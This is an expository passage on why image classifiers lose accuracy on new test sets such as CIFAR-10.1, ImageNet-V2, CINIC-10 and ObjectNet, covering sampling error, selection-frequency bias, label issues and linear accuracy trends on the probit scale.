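Let $S$ be the original test set, drawn from distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and $S'$ the new one, drawn from $\mathcal{D}'$. Recht and colleagues split the change in a classifier's error rate $L$ into three parts. With the signs arranged so that a rise in error is positive, the split is

$$L_{S'} - L_S = \underbrace{(L_{\mathcal{D}} - L_S)}_{\text{adaptivity gap}} + \underbrace{(L_{\mathcal{D}'} - L_{\mathcal{D}})}_{\text{distribution gap}} + \underbrace{(L_{S'} - L_{\mathcal{D}'})}_{\text{sampling error}}$$

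For ResNet-152 the left side is $33.0 - 21.7 = 11.3$ points.

Sampling error is the easiest part of the accuracy drop to rule out. With 10,000 images, a 99.99% confidence interval extends only about two percentage points either way. CIFAR-10.1 is smaller, but for a classifier with 90% accuracy, its 95% interval still extends only a little over one point either way.

The adaptivity gap comes from reusing the same test pictures. For nearly ten years, researchers had tried designs and settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and kept the ones with the best scores. Some of those scores must have been partly luck on those pictures. Before the experiment, many people would have expected this to explain most of any drop in accuracy.

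Recht and colleagues argue from the slopes that tuning to the old test set was not the main cause of the drop in accuracy. Later classifiers have been through more rounds of tuning, so if tuning were the main cause, more of their apparent progress would be luck. For example, if a new design gained two points on the old test set, one of them by luck, it would gain only one point on fresh pictures, a slope of 0.5. The measured slopes were 1.69 (95% confidence interval 1.63 to 1.76) and 1.11 (1.07 to 1.19), so each point gained on the old pictures came with more than one point, on average, on the new ones.

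This argument does not rule out one form of adaptivity, as Recht and colleagues acknowledge. If tuning had raised every classifier's original score by the same five points, the whole line would be five points lower with the same slope. They think a proper test would need pictures from the same distribution as the original, for instance a second test set that the dataset's creators had withheld for several years. As far as they knew, no such set existed for either dataset.

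Another of their experiments makes a large constant effect unlikely, at least on CIFAR-10. They mixed the official test pictures into the training set and held out 10,000 former training pictures instead, repeating this with five different held-out groups. The Wide ResNet scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on these groups, slightly above its score on the official test set. Nobody had used those groups to compare classifiers, so a score inflated by several points should have fallen. The experiment is not conclusive, because researchers also choose settings that let a network fit its training pictures well.

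That leaves the distribution gap. Recht and colleagues looked for an obvious difference between the old and new CIFAR-10 pictures and didn't find one:

- About 8% of the original test pictures were near-duplicates of training pictures, and classifiers got almost all of these right. For a network with 93% accuracy overall, solving $0.93 = 0.92a + 0.08 \times 1$ gives $a = 0.924$ on the other pictures, so the duplicates explain only 0.6 points of a drop of about eight.
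- Choosing new training settings to suit the new test set raised one network's accuracy on it from 85.3% to 85.8%.
- Adding half of the new pictures to the training set raised accuracy on the other half from 84.9% to 85.1% in one trial and 85.4% in another. This is a weak test, since 1,000 pictures are few beside the 50,000 already there.
- A network trained to tell old test pictures from new ones was right at most 53.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Liu and He's networks did far better at telling web collections apart, but they had a million training pictures per collection, and this one had 1,600.

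### Selection frequency and the three versions of ImageNet-V2

The researchers built three versions of ImageNet-V2 from the same pool of candidate pictures and checked the labels in all three by hand. The versions differed only in the rule for choosing pictures by selection frequency, so the researchers could see the effect of that one step.

| Version | Rule for each class | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
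|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | Ten pictures with the same mix of frequencies as the original | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Threshold0.7 | Ten pictures with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| TopImages | The ten pictures with the highest frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

"ImageNet-V2" usually means MatchedFrequency, and all the ImageNet-V2 results above come from it. Accuracy is about 14 points higher on TopImages, roughly the gap between the weakest and strongest networks developed after AlexNet. ImageNet classifiers do slightly better on TopImages than on the original test set, so an experiment that used only TopImages would have found no drop in accuracy.

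Pictures that most workers tick are evidently easier for classifiers too, which makes the MatchedFrequency result more puzzling. The same workers gave the original validation pictures an average frequency of 0.71, slightly below the new set's 0.73. If anything, the new pictures should have been slightly easier, but accuracy on them was almost twelve points lower.

### How noisy matching selects harder pictures

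*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) offers a likely explanation for most of this drop. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of a picture's true selection frequency, the share of all such workers who would tick it. The estimate is as likely to be too high as too low for any picture, but matching on the estimate still produces a bias.

They illustrate the problem with two piles of coins. Every coin in pile A is rigged to land heads, while those in pile B are fair. Someone flips each coin ten times and keeps only the pile B coins that landed heads every time, about one in a thousand. In those ten flips, the kept coins match pile A perfectly, but in ten more flips each would land heads only about five times. The first ten flips can't reveal this difference because they were used to choose the coins.

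The same thing can happen with pictures. Most ImageNet pictures have high true frequencies because they had already passed one round of annotation, while many of the unfiltered Flickr candidates have low ones. Suppose that workers tick easy pictures 80% of the time and hard ones 50% of the time, and that 80% of the ImageNet pictures are easy but only 20% of the Flickr candidates are. If seven of ten workers ticked a picture, then by Bayes' rule the chance that it is hard is about 13% if it came from ImageNet and 70% if it came from Flickr. Replacing an ImageNet picture with a Flickr picture that has the same measured frequency of 0.7 will therefore usually replace an easy picture with a hard one.

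More workers reduce the bias but don't remove it. Engstrom and colleagues work this out for a simple model in which the true frequencies of the Flickr candidates follow a Beta$(\alpha, \beta)$ distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, and those of ImageNet follow Beta$(\alpha+1, \beta)$, which leans towards higher values. If $n$ workers judge each picture, the matched set has the distribution

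$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{ImageNet}}(s) + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{Flickr}}(s),$$

where $s$ is the true selection frequency. With $\alpha = \beta = 2$ and ten workers, the set behaves as if 71% of it came from the intended distribution and 29% from the unfiltered candidates. With 40 workers, the unfiltered share falls to 9%.

Engstrom and colleagues checked whether this had happened by asking 40 new workers to judge each picture, with old and new pictures mixed in the same grids. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for ImageNet-V2. Both figures are well above those of Recht and colleagues, probably because the later study paid more and admitted only workers with good records. But ImageNet-V2 was now 4.5 points below the original, whereas in the earlier study it had been two points above.

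The first study's data show signs of the same bias. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with only five workers' judgements per picture, the accuracy drop grew from about 12 points to 14, as expected if noise is the cause. They also matched pictures using half of the judgements and measured selection frequency with the other half, and found that the half used for matching overstated it by two to three points.

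They then estimated how accurate each classifier would be on ImageNet-V2 if its pictures had the same true selection frequencies as the original. The calculation is the weighted average used earlier for subclasses, with levels of selection frequency in place of kinds of airplane:

$$\int \Pr(\text{correct} \mid s, \text{ImageNet-V2})\; p_{\text{ImageNet}}(s)\, ds$$

Using the 40 workers' frequencies without correction reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Those frequencies are still somewhat noisy, so this estimate has a milder form of the original bias. A standard correction called the jackknife estimates the remaining bias from how the result changes when each worker is left out in turn. It reduced the drop to 4.6 points. A statistical model of the true frequencies gave 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5. By that estimate, differences in selection frequency account for about 8.1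 of the 11.7 points.

The remaining 3.6 points could come from tuning on the old test set or from other differences between the pictures, and the method can't separate the two. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that the true remainder is smaller. Some workers tick more freely than others whatever the picture, which adds noise that their model leaves out. Also, all the pictures had to satisfy the later annotators, but the old ones had to satisfy the original annotators too. But the 3.6 figure depends on the assumed shapes of the curves and on a group of workers who behaved quite differently from the first group. The estimate can't be repeated on the original data, which have too few judgements per picture.

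The correction doesn't change the measured accuracies, and ResNet-152 still gets only 67.0% of the ImageNet-V2 pictures right, but it does change the explanation for the drop. Much of the drop comes from the test set being harder than its makers intended, and much less of it from an unknown weakness that appears on equally easy pictures.

The correction also weakens the argument from the slopes, because it lowers the ImageNet slope from 1.13 to 1.01 ± 0.09 for the same classifiers. That slope still shows no clear sign of diminishing returns, but it could now be slightly below 1. The correction doesn't affect the CIFAR-10 slope of 1.69, since Recht and colleagues chose those images by eye rather than by matching workers' votes.

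### Pictures with several valid labels

*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) instead attributes a substantial part of the drop to a larger share of ImageNet-V2 pictures with more than one valid label. A classifier can give a correct answer for such a picture and still be marked wrong, as in the earlier example of the guitar on a couch.

*Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) reports a re-annotation of ImageNet-V2 in which 23.85% of the pictures had two labels and another 24.03% had more than two. The paper also reports tests of 57 classifiers on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2. The classifiers were consistently more accurate on pictures with a single label.

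The size of the increase over the original dataset is harder to establish. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* reports several labels for 33.3% of the original validation pictures, 14.6 points below the 47.9% for ImageNet-V2. If classifiers named the "wrong" valid object in half of the extra pictures, they would lose about seven points of accuracy. But the two figures come from different annotation projects, and more thorough annotators find more objects. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) describes an earlier project that checked 20,000 of the original validation pictures and found several valid labels in only about 20%. The two estimates for the original dataset therefore differ by about as much as the two datasets appear to.

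This explanation may also overlap with that of Engstrom and colleagues. For example, a picture of a small guitar in a cluttered living room could have several valid labels and also be one that workers often fail to tick. So the points attributed to the two causes can't simply be added.

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* reports that about 12% of ImageNet's original labels are wrong and that 3.8% of the pictures show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. Corrected labels raise accuracy by at most 1.2 points for classifiers trained in the usual way, but by 5 to 6 points for multimodal language models, which take both pictures and text. This may be because ordinary classifiers have learned ImageNet's labelling habits, including its mistakes. Test sets derived from ImageNet have similar faults, so bad labels probably account for part of any classifier's error on them.

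### Whether people find the new pictures harder

Recht and colleagues tested nine graduate students on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 to see whether people also do worse on the new pictures. If they did, the drop would be weaker evidence of a weakness in classifiers. The test used only the hardest 5% or so of each set, the 500 old and 115 new pictures that the fewest classifiers got right. The students saw them in random order without knowing which set each came from. Four students did better on the old pictures and five on the new ones, and their average accuracy was about 77% on the old pictures and 78% on the new.

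So the hardest new pictures were no harder for people than the hardest old ones. Recht and colleagues call the study preliminary, and each student's score on the 115 new pictures is uncertain by about eight percentage points either way. The study also left out the other 95% of each test set, and people may or may not find those pictures equally easy in the two sets.

ImageNet is a much harder test for people because they have to learn 1,000 classes, many of them dog breeds. In 2014, Russakovsky and colleagues tested two trained annotators on the original competition pictures, counting an answer as right if the correct label was among five guesses. Their error rates were 5.1% and 12.0%. Because people's error rates can differ this much, a fair comparison of the old and new test sets needs the same people to label both.

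Taori and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were about equally accurate on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2. This may be compatible with the lower selection frequencies that Engstrom and colleagues measured for the ImageNet-V2 pictures, because the tasks were different. The Mechanical Turk workers who selected pictures had little or no training and only had to say whether a picture contained, for example, a Lhasa apso. Someone who has studied the classes may recognise the dog in a picture that an untrained worker would not select.

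## Moderate shift: another dataset with the same class names

CINIC-10 and STL-10 have the same or nearly the same class names as CIFAR-10, but unlike CIFAR-10.1, they contain images from ImageNet, and nobody matched their subclasses to CIFAR-10's. The accuracy of a typical network trained on CIFAR-10 drops by about 25 percentage points on CINIC-10's ImageNet images, roughly three times the drop expected on CIFAR-10.1.

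### A ResNet-18 on CINIC-10

Das, Massa and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Data Augmentation on Knowledge Distillation*, trained five versions of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tested them on the 70,000 ImageNet pictures in CINIC-10's test split. The versions differ in data augmentation, which alters the training pictures to give the network more variety. Standard augmentation crops and flips pictures at random, and Cutout blanks out parts of them. Mixup blends two pictures and their labels, while CutMix pastes a patch of one picture into another and mixes the labels in proportion.

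The CIFAR-10.1 column is an estimate from the line that Recht and colleagues fitted to their own classifiers. The other accuracies are measurements.

| Augmentation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 (estimate) | CINIC-10, ImageNet part | Drop from CIFAR-10 to CINIC-10, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.2% | 71% | 60.0% | 25.2 |
| Mixup | 86.8% | 74% | 61.4% | 25.4 |
| Cutout | 88.0% | 76% | 63.0% | 25.0 |
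| Standard | 94.0% | 86% | 68.7% | 25.3 |
| CutMix | 95.4% | 89% | 71.6% | 23.8 |

The drop in accuracy is almost the same in every row. Standard augmentation added 8.8 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 8.7 on the ImageNet pictures, so it helped on both datasets but did not narrow the gap. The network's error rate rose more than fivefold with standard augmentation, from 6.0% to 31.3%, and 2.7-fold without it, from 14.8% to 40.0%.

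Sampling error is negligible because, with 70,000 pictures, a 95% confidence interval extends only about a third of a percentage point either way. But two training runs of the same network can differ by more than that, so the slightly smaller drop with CutMix may be due to variation between runs.

Das and colleagues also trained two smaller networks, LeNet and AlexNet, to reproduce the ResNet's probabilities (knowledge distillation). Without augmentation, LeNet's accuracy fell from 65.2% to 45.7% and AlexNet's from 76.9% to 54.4%. These drops of 19.5 and 22.5 points are smaller than the ResNet's because the small networks started from lower accuracy. All three networks kept about 70% of their original accuracy, so the small ones were no more robust.

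The most accurate ResNet did not produce the most accurate small network. AlexNet scored 49.9% on the ImageNet pictures when it learned from the ResNet trained with CutMix, compared with 54.4% when it learned from the ResNet trained without augmentation. The change of dataset does not explain this gap, since AlexNet also scored about five points lower with the CutMix-trained ResNet on CIFAR-10 itself.

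### Gazelles as deer

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) stretched the class names further than in CINIC-10. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, they built ImageNet-Far, a test set of images from ImageNet categories that only loosely fit the CIFAR-10 classes. Its "deer" include gazelles and ibexes, which are in the same family as cattle and goats, and its "horses" include zebras.

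They trained eight kinds of network on 9,000 CIFAR-10 pictures at a time. Average accuracy was 83.5% on other CIFAR-10 pictures and 49.4% on ImageNet-Far, a drop of 34 points. The ResNet-18 without augmentation started from a similar accuracy and lost 25 points on CINIC-10. The nine-point difference is consistent with the idea that less familiar subclasses reduce accuracy more, but the comparison is rough because the networks differed and Das and colleagues had 50,000 training pictures.

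The labels in ImageNet-Far are debatable, but a person who had to choose one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes for a gazelle would probably still choose "deer". The labels alone are therefore unlikely to explain the low accuracy. Classifying the gazelle as a dog is a worse mistake than classifying it as a horse, although both count as errors.

Peterson and colleagues tested whether better training labels would help. They collected about 50 human judgements for each picture in the CIFAR-10 test set and trained on the full spread of answers. If 40 of 50 people called a blurry animal a cat and 10 called it a dog, the network learned from a label of 80% cat and 20% dog. Because only the test pictures had these labels, the researchers trained on the test set and tested on the 50,000 training pictures.

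The new labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 49.4% to 51.4% on ImageNet-Far. The gain on ImageNet-Far was twice as large, but it recovered only a small part of the 34-point drop in accuracy from CIFAR-10.

### Choices that change the score

Testing a CIFAR-10 classifier on STL-10 requires deciding how to handle images of the wrong size and one class that doesn't match. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) describes rules that work for both STL-10 and CINIC-10.

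#### Image size

STL-10's pictures are 96×96 pixels, while CIFAR-10's are 32×32. Averaging each 3×3 block of pixels gives the right size but loses fine detail. Keeping one pixel in nine preserves sharper contrasts but leaves jagged edges. Cutting out the central 32×32 pixels keeps all the detail there but may show only the middle of an airplane's fuselage. The same network can score differently on each version, so an STL-10 result is hard to interpret without knowing the resizing method. CINIC-10 avoids this problem because its pictures come already shrunk.

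#### Classes without a counterpart

STL-10 has a monkey class in place of CIFAR-10's frog class. A CIFAR-10 classifier cannot predict "monkey", so every monkey image left in the test set counts as an error. STL-10 has 1,300 labelled images in each of its ten classes, so a classifier that correctly labels 75% of the images in the other nine classes would score 67.5% overall.

Miller and colleagues remove the monkeys, which leaves 11,700 pictures. They also remove the frogs from the CIFAR-10 test set so that both accuracies cover the same nine classes. This matters if frogs are unusually easy or hard to classify. A classifier with 94% accuracy on all of CIFAR-10 and 97% on frogs has an accuracy of $(10 \times 94 - 97)/9 = 93.7\%$ on the other nine classes. The correction is small here, but it grows with the number of classes removed.

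#### Answers that cannot be right

The classifier may still predict "frog" after the frog pictures are removed. Miller and colleagues prevent this by masking the frog score, which means ignoring it when they pick the highest score. Suppose a picture of a deer gets a score of 2.4 for "frog", 2.1 for "deer" and less for everything else. Masking changes the prediction from "frog", which would count as an error, to "deer".

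Masking the frog class can't turn a right answer into a wrong one, because if the labelled class had the highest score before masking, it still does afterwards. Masking can raise accuracy by at most the share of pictures that the classifier would have called frogs, so if that share is 3%, the gain is at most three percentage points. The masked accuracy is the relevant one if a real user of the classifier would also know that no frogs can appear. Otherwise, it slightly overstates the accuracy the user would get.

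Masking matters more for a classifier with 1,000 classes. Miller and colleagues tested ImageNet classifiers on CIFAR-10 without further training. They first listed by hand the ImageNet classes that belong to each CIFAR-10 class. For example, ImageNet has more than 100 dog breeds, which all count as "dog". For each image, they ignored the scores of all unlisted classes, found the remaining ImageNet class with the highest score, and used the CIFAR-10 class it belongs to as the prediction.

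Adding up the probabilities within each group is another reasonable rule, and it can give a different answer. Suppose a classifier gives 0.2 to each of three dog breeds and 0.3 to "tabby", a kind of cat. The highest-score rule gives "cat", but the adding rule gives "dog", which has a total of 0.6. The adding rule seems fairer when a network recognises a dog but can't identify the breed, although it may favour classes with many subclasses.

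#### Class proportions

The ImageNet part of CINIC-10's test split has 7,000 pictures per class, and the nine-class version of STL-10 has 1,300. The CIFAR-10 test set is also balanced, so differences in class proportions explain none of the drop on either dataset. CIFAR-10.1 comes in two versions that share about 90% of their pictures, but only one of them is exactly balanced, with 200 pictures per class.

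Suppose a classifier with ten classes is right on 60% of cats and 90% of each other class. Its accuracy is 87% if cats are a tenth of the pictures and 84% if they are a fifth. The average of the per-class accuracies is 87% both times, so it is a better choice when the class proportions differ.

### CIFAR-10 pictures inside CINIC-10

CINIC-10 contains all of CIFAR-10, so its official test split is a misleading test of dataset shift. Darlow and colleagues divided the dataset into three splits of 90,000 pictures, each with 20,000 from CIFAR-10. The test split includes the entire CIFAR-10 test set and 10,000 of CIFAR-10's training pictures.

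Suppose that a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 gets 95% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures right, all of the training pictures, and 70% of the ImageNet pictures. Its accuracy on the whole test split is

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 0.95 + 10{,}000 \times 1.00 + 70{,}000 \times 0.70}{90{,}000} = \frac{68{,}500}{90{,}000} = 76.1\%.$$

The drop from CIFAR-10 is 25 points, but it appears to be 19. The validation split understates the drop slightly more. All 20,000 of its CIFAR-10 pictures come from the original training set, so the same classifier would score 76.7% there.

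The mixture also hides some of the difference between classifiers. If a new training method raised accuracy on the ImageNet pictures by nine points and left accuracy on the other pictures unchanged, accuracy on the whole split would rise by only seven points.

This is easy to fix because each file name records the picture's source. Das et al. and Miller et al. kept only the 70,000 ImageNet pictures in the test split, while Peterson et al. used all 210,000 from the three splits. Using all of them is equally fair for a network trained only on CIFAR-10, because none of them were in its training data.

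If a paper reports only the combined score $R$, a reader can estimate the missing number by working backwards. With accuracies in percent,

$$a_{\text{ImageNet}} = \frac{9R - a_{\text{test}} - a_{\text{train}}}{7},$$

where $a_{\text{test}}$ and $a_{\text{train}}$ are the accuracies on the CIFAR-10 test and training pictures. In the example, this gives $(685 - 95 - 100)/7 = 70\%$.

Even after the CIFAR-10 pictures are removed, a network that was pretrained on ImageNet before training on CIFAR-10 may already have seen some of the test pictures, because CINIC-10 and STL-10 both took pictures from ImageNet. It may also have learned their ImageNet labels, which are more specific than "bird" or "ship". A small drop in accuracy could therefore mean that the network classifies new pictures well, or that some of the test pictures were not new to it.

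### ObjectNet

ObjectNet, which Barbu, Mayo and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a harder test for classifiers trained on ImageNet. It contains photographs of objects in a variety of scenes, and 113 of its classes overlap with ImageNet's. The team controlled the background, object rotation and camera viewpoint, whereas CINIC-10 uses ImageNet images without such controls.

These controls remove patterns common in ordinary photographs. People usually photograph a chair upright, from the front or side, and standing on a floor. A classifier can learn to rely on the floor and the upright shape, which will improve its accuracy on a held-out test set from the same websites, but both cues are missing when a chair is lying on its side on a bed.

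The original evaluation found accuracies about 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet. Borji later argued that part of this drop came from giving the classifiers whole scenes containing several objects, which causes the same scoring problem as the guitar on the couch. Borji marked the position of the labelled objects and ran the classifiers on those areas alone, which recovered around 10 to 15 points but still left a large drop.

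ObjectNet and ImageNet share 113 classes. An ImageNet classifier's accuracy on the ObjectNet pictures from these classes depends on whether its predictions can include the other 887 ImageNet classes. The right comparison is with its ImageNet accuracy on the same 113 classes, since these may be easier or harder than the rest.

The original drop applies to ordinary ImageNet classifiers of the time. Miller and colleagues also tested two CLIP models, which had learned from 400 million captioned web pictures and received no further training on ImageNet. On ObjectNet, both scored well above ordinary classifiers with the same ImageNet accuracy. The same paper cites earlier findings that special training methods, such as extra augmentation or training on deliberately misleading pictures, brought no such improvement on ObjectNet.

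ObjectNet counts as a moderate shift regardless of the size of the drop, because the term refers to how people made the dataset. Unlike CINIC-10, it tests how well a classifier performs when unusual views are common, so a 40-point drop on ObjectNet is a poor predictor of the drop on an ordinary collection of photographs.

ImageNet-A is a more extreme case because it contains only labelled web pictures that a ResNet-50 got wrong. That network's accuracy on it is low by construction and does not measure how common such pictures are. ObjectNet controls poses and backgrounds and does not select pictures by a classifier's mistakes, so its results are easier to interpret.

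### Tracing the lost accuracy

A network trained on CIFAR-10 could score lower on CINIC-10's ImageNet pictures because they are unfamiliar to it. The pictures could also be hard for any network, perhaps because shrinking removed too much detail or because many labels are wrong. Darlow and colleagues published benchmark results for networks trained on CINIC-10 itself, which help distinguish these explanations.

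Their ResNet-18 had an error rate of 9.7% on the whole test split, or an accuracy of 90.3%. Even if it got all 20,000 CIFAR-10 pictures right, its accuracy on the ImageNet pictures must have been at least

$$\frac{9 \times 90.27 - 2 \times 100}{7} = 87.5\%.$$

The ResNet-18 that Das and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with standard augmentation scored 68.7% on the same ImageNet pictures. Including ImageNet pictures in the training data therefore recovers at least about 19 of the 25 lost points. Lost detail alone can't explain those 19 points, because both networks classified the same shrunken test pictures. Random labelling mistakes can't explain them either, because training can't help a network predict random mistakes.

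That leaves at most six or seven points to be explained by pictures that are harder for this kind of network regardless of its training data. The estimate is rough because the two groups may have trained their networks differently. The network trained on CINIC-10 also had at least 90,000 training pictures, compared with 50,000 for the other network, so some of its advantage may come from having more pictures rather than from a closer match between the training and test pictures.

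The 19 recoverable points could come from unfamiliar subclasses, from smaller or off-centre objects, or from labelling habits, such as classing cows as "deer", which a network can learn from CINIC-10's training images. The comparison does not separate these causes.

Separating the effects of labelling, subclasses and framing would take new measurements on the same pictures. Relabelling a sample under CIFAR-10's written rules would show how many of the "errors" are disagreements about what a class means. Because CINIC-10 file names record each picture's ImageNet category, researchers could compare accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar subclasses. Cropping the original photographs around the object before shrinking them would show how much framing affects accuracy.

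On STL-10, removing the monkey images and masking the frog score eliminate the class mismatch, and the balanced classes rule out label shift. But the pictures come from ImageNet, so differences in content, framing and labelling can all contribute to any remaining drop. For ImageNet-Far, Peterson and colleagues made the subclasses less familiar and the labels more debatable together, so we can't tell how much of the 34-point drop each change caused.

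ObjectNet's controls make its content easier to describe, and Borji's experiment shows that the rest of the scene accounts for a substantial part of the drop. But there are two possible explanations for those 10 to 15 points. Cropping removes other objects that the classifier might correctly name, which corrects a fault in the scoring. It also makes the labelled object larger in the classifier's input, which makes the task easier.

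## How accuracy on the two datasets is related

A classifier's accuracy on its source dataset often predicts its accuracy on a new one well, even when accuracy on the new dataset is far lower. The linear trends on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2 were early evidence of this, but they covered only recreated test sets and mostly neural networks. Miller and colleagues looked for the same pattern under many other shifts. They trained over 3,000 classifiers, from logistic regression and nearest neighbours to large neural networks, and ran about 100,000 evaluations, including some of partly trained models.

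For each pair of datasets, they plotted every classifier's new accuracy against its source accuracy and fitted a straight line. The R² in the table is the share of the variation in new accuracy that the line accounts for, so an R² of 1 means every point lies on the line.

| Source dataset | New dataset | R² | Classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | 0.997 | 1,060 |
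| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, ImageNet part | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10, nine classes | 0.995 | 456 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| FMoW | FMoW, later years | 0.984 | 162 |

CIFAR-10.2 is a second remake of CIFAR-10, with different annotators. FMoW contains satellite images of buildings and land.

Accuracy can drop a lot even when R² is high. A good ResNet loses about 25 points on CINIC-10's ImageNet pictures, but its CIFAR-10 accuracy still predicts its CINIC-10 accuracy quite closely.

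### The probit scale

A straight line in percentages can't hold everywhere. The one that Recht and colleagues fitted to CIFAR-10.1, with a slope of 1.69, gives 0% for a classifier with 43% source accuracy, although random guessing would score 10%. Miller and colleagues therefore fitted their lines on the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy $a$ with $\Phi^{-1}(a)$. Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. Going from 84% to 97.7% therefore counts as much as going from 50% to 84%. The fitted line is

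$$\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{new}}) = u\,\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{orig}}) + v.$$

For ImageNet-V2 and CIFAR-10.2, the change of scale raised R² from 0.98 to nearly 1.

The scale also changes how the CIFAR-10.1 results look. The table converts the accuracies that Recht and colleagues measured.

| Classifier | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | Drop in points | Drop on the probit scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
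| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 0.47 |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 0.47 |
| cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 | 0.44 |
| Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |

The weakest classifier lost four times as many percentage points of accuracy as the strongest. On the probit scale, all the classifiers lost about the same amount, so the slope $u$ is close to 1. The better classifiers lost fewer points mainly because the same drop on the probit scale is a smaller drop in percentage points when accuracy is near 100%.

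Das and colleagues tested seven networks on CINIC-10, of which LeNet was the weakest and the ResNet trained with CutMix was the strongest. Between these two, probit accuracy rises by 1.29 on CIFAR-10 but by only 0.68 on CINIC-10's ImageNet pictures, a slope of about 0.5. A line through these two networks predicts the accuracy of the other five to within about 1.5 percentage points. On the probit scale, a gain on CIFAR-10 therefore comes with an almost equal gain on CIFAR-10.1 but a gain only about half as large on CINIC-10.

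### Changes that move a classifier along the line

Most ordinary ways of improving a classifier move it along the line. Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10.2 and CINIC-10 by changing three things:

- **Settings.** They varied the depth of a ResNet from 18 to 101 layers, along with its learning rate and regularisation, and also varied the settings of two simpler methods.
- **Training time.** They tested each ResNet after every one of its 350 passes through the training data.
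- **Amount of data.** They trained on random subsets of CIFAR-10 with between 1,000 and 40,000 pictures.

All the results stayed close to the original line, with an R² of about 0.99. So if a ResNet that has barely started training and a fully trained random-features classifier both have 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, they should do about equally well on the new pictures.

Taori and colleagues cut the number of training pictures per class by factors of up to 32 and, in a separate experiment, reduced the number of classes. Accuracy fell on both ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, in keeping with the linear trend. Recht and colleagues tested one CIFAR-10 network that had undergone adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to a picture. Even that network was almost exactly on the line for CIFAR-10.1.

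Where the two accuracies follow such a line, the classifier with the highest source accuracy is also a good choice for the new dataset. Later researchers found a similar line for how often pairs of classifiers agree, which is useful when the new pictures have no labels.

### Why the classical bound does not predict a line

Older theory offers a much looser guarantee. For a classifier $f$, a source distribution $D$ and a new distribution $D'$, it has the form

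$$|\text{acc}_D(f) - \text{acc}_{D'}(f)| \le d(D, D'),$$

where $d$ is a distance between the distributions. One choice is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that $D$ and $D'$ give to the same event. "The classifier labels this image correctly" is one such event, so its probability cannot differ by more than $d$.

If $d$ is 0.3, a classifier with 94% source accuracy could score anywhere from 64% to 100% on the new dataset, and one with 85% could score anywhere from 55% to 100%. The bound is consistent with both classifiers lying on the line for CINIC-10, but it is also consistent with the weaker one scoring higher than the stronger one on the new dataset. If a program could always tell which dataset a picture came from, $d$ would be 1 and the bound would allow any accuracy.

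A small $d$ makes the new accuracy predictable only by forcing it to be nearly equal to the source accuracy. The bound therefore can't explain why the new accuracy is often both predictable and much lower than the source accuracy. Explaining this requires a further assumption about how classifiers or images resemble one another.

### A model of difficulty and skill

Recht and colleagues show how a line could arise in a model where each image has a difficulty $\tau$ and each classifier $j$ has a skill $s_j$. The classifier labels the image correctly with probability $\Phi(s_j - \tau)$, which is 50% when skill equals difficulty and rises towards 100% as skill increases. The difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$.

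To find the accuracy on the whole set, let $\varepsilon$ be a standard normal variable. Then $\Phi(s_j - \tau)$ is the probability that $\varepsilon \le s_j - \tau$, or equivalently that $\varepsilon + \tau \le s_j$. The sum $\varepsilon + \tau$ is also normal, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2 + 1$, so the accuracy is

$$a_j = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s_j - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

Now take two test sets with means $\mu_1, \mu_2$ and variances $\sigma_1^2, \sigma_2^2$. The first accuracy gives the skill, $s_j = \mu_1 + \sqrt{\sigma_1^2+1}\;\Phi^{-1}(a_{j,1})$. Substituting this into the formula for the second set gives

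$$\Phi^{-1}(a_{j,2}) = \underbrace{\frac{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+1}}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}}_{u}\;\Phi^{-1}(a_{j,1}) + \underbrace{\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}}_{v}.$$

The skill has dropped out, so every classifier lies on the same line.

For example, if the mean difficulty is 0 on the old set and 0.5 on the new one, and both variances are 1, then the slope is 1 and $v = -0.5/\sqrt{2} \approx -0.354$. A classifier with 95% accuracy on the old set has a probit accuracy of 1.645, which falls to 1.291 on the new set, or about 90%. For a classifier with 80% accuracy, it falls from 0.842 to 0.488, or about 69%. The same increase in difficulty lowers the first classifier's accuracy by 5 points and the second's by 11.

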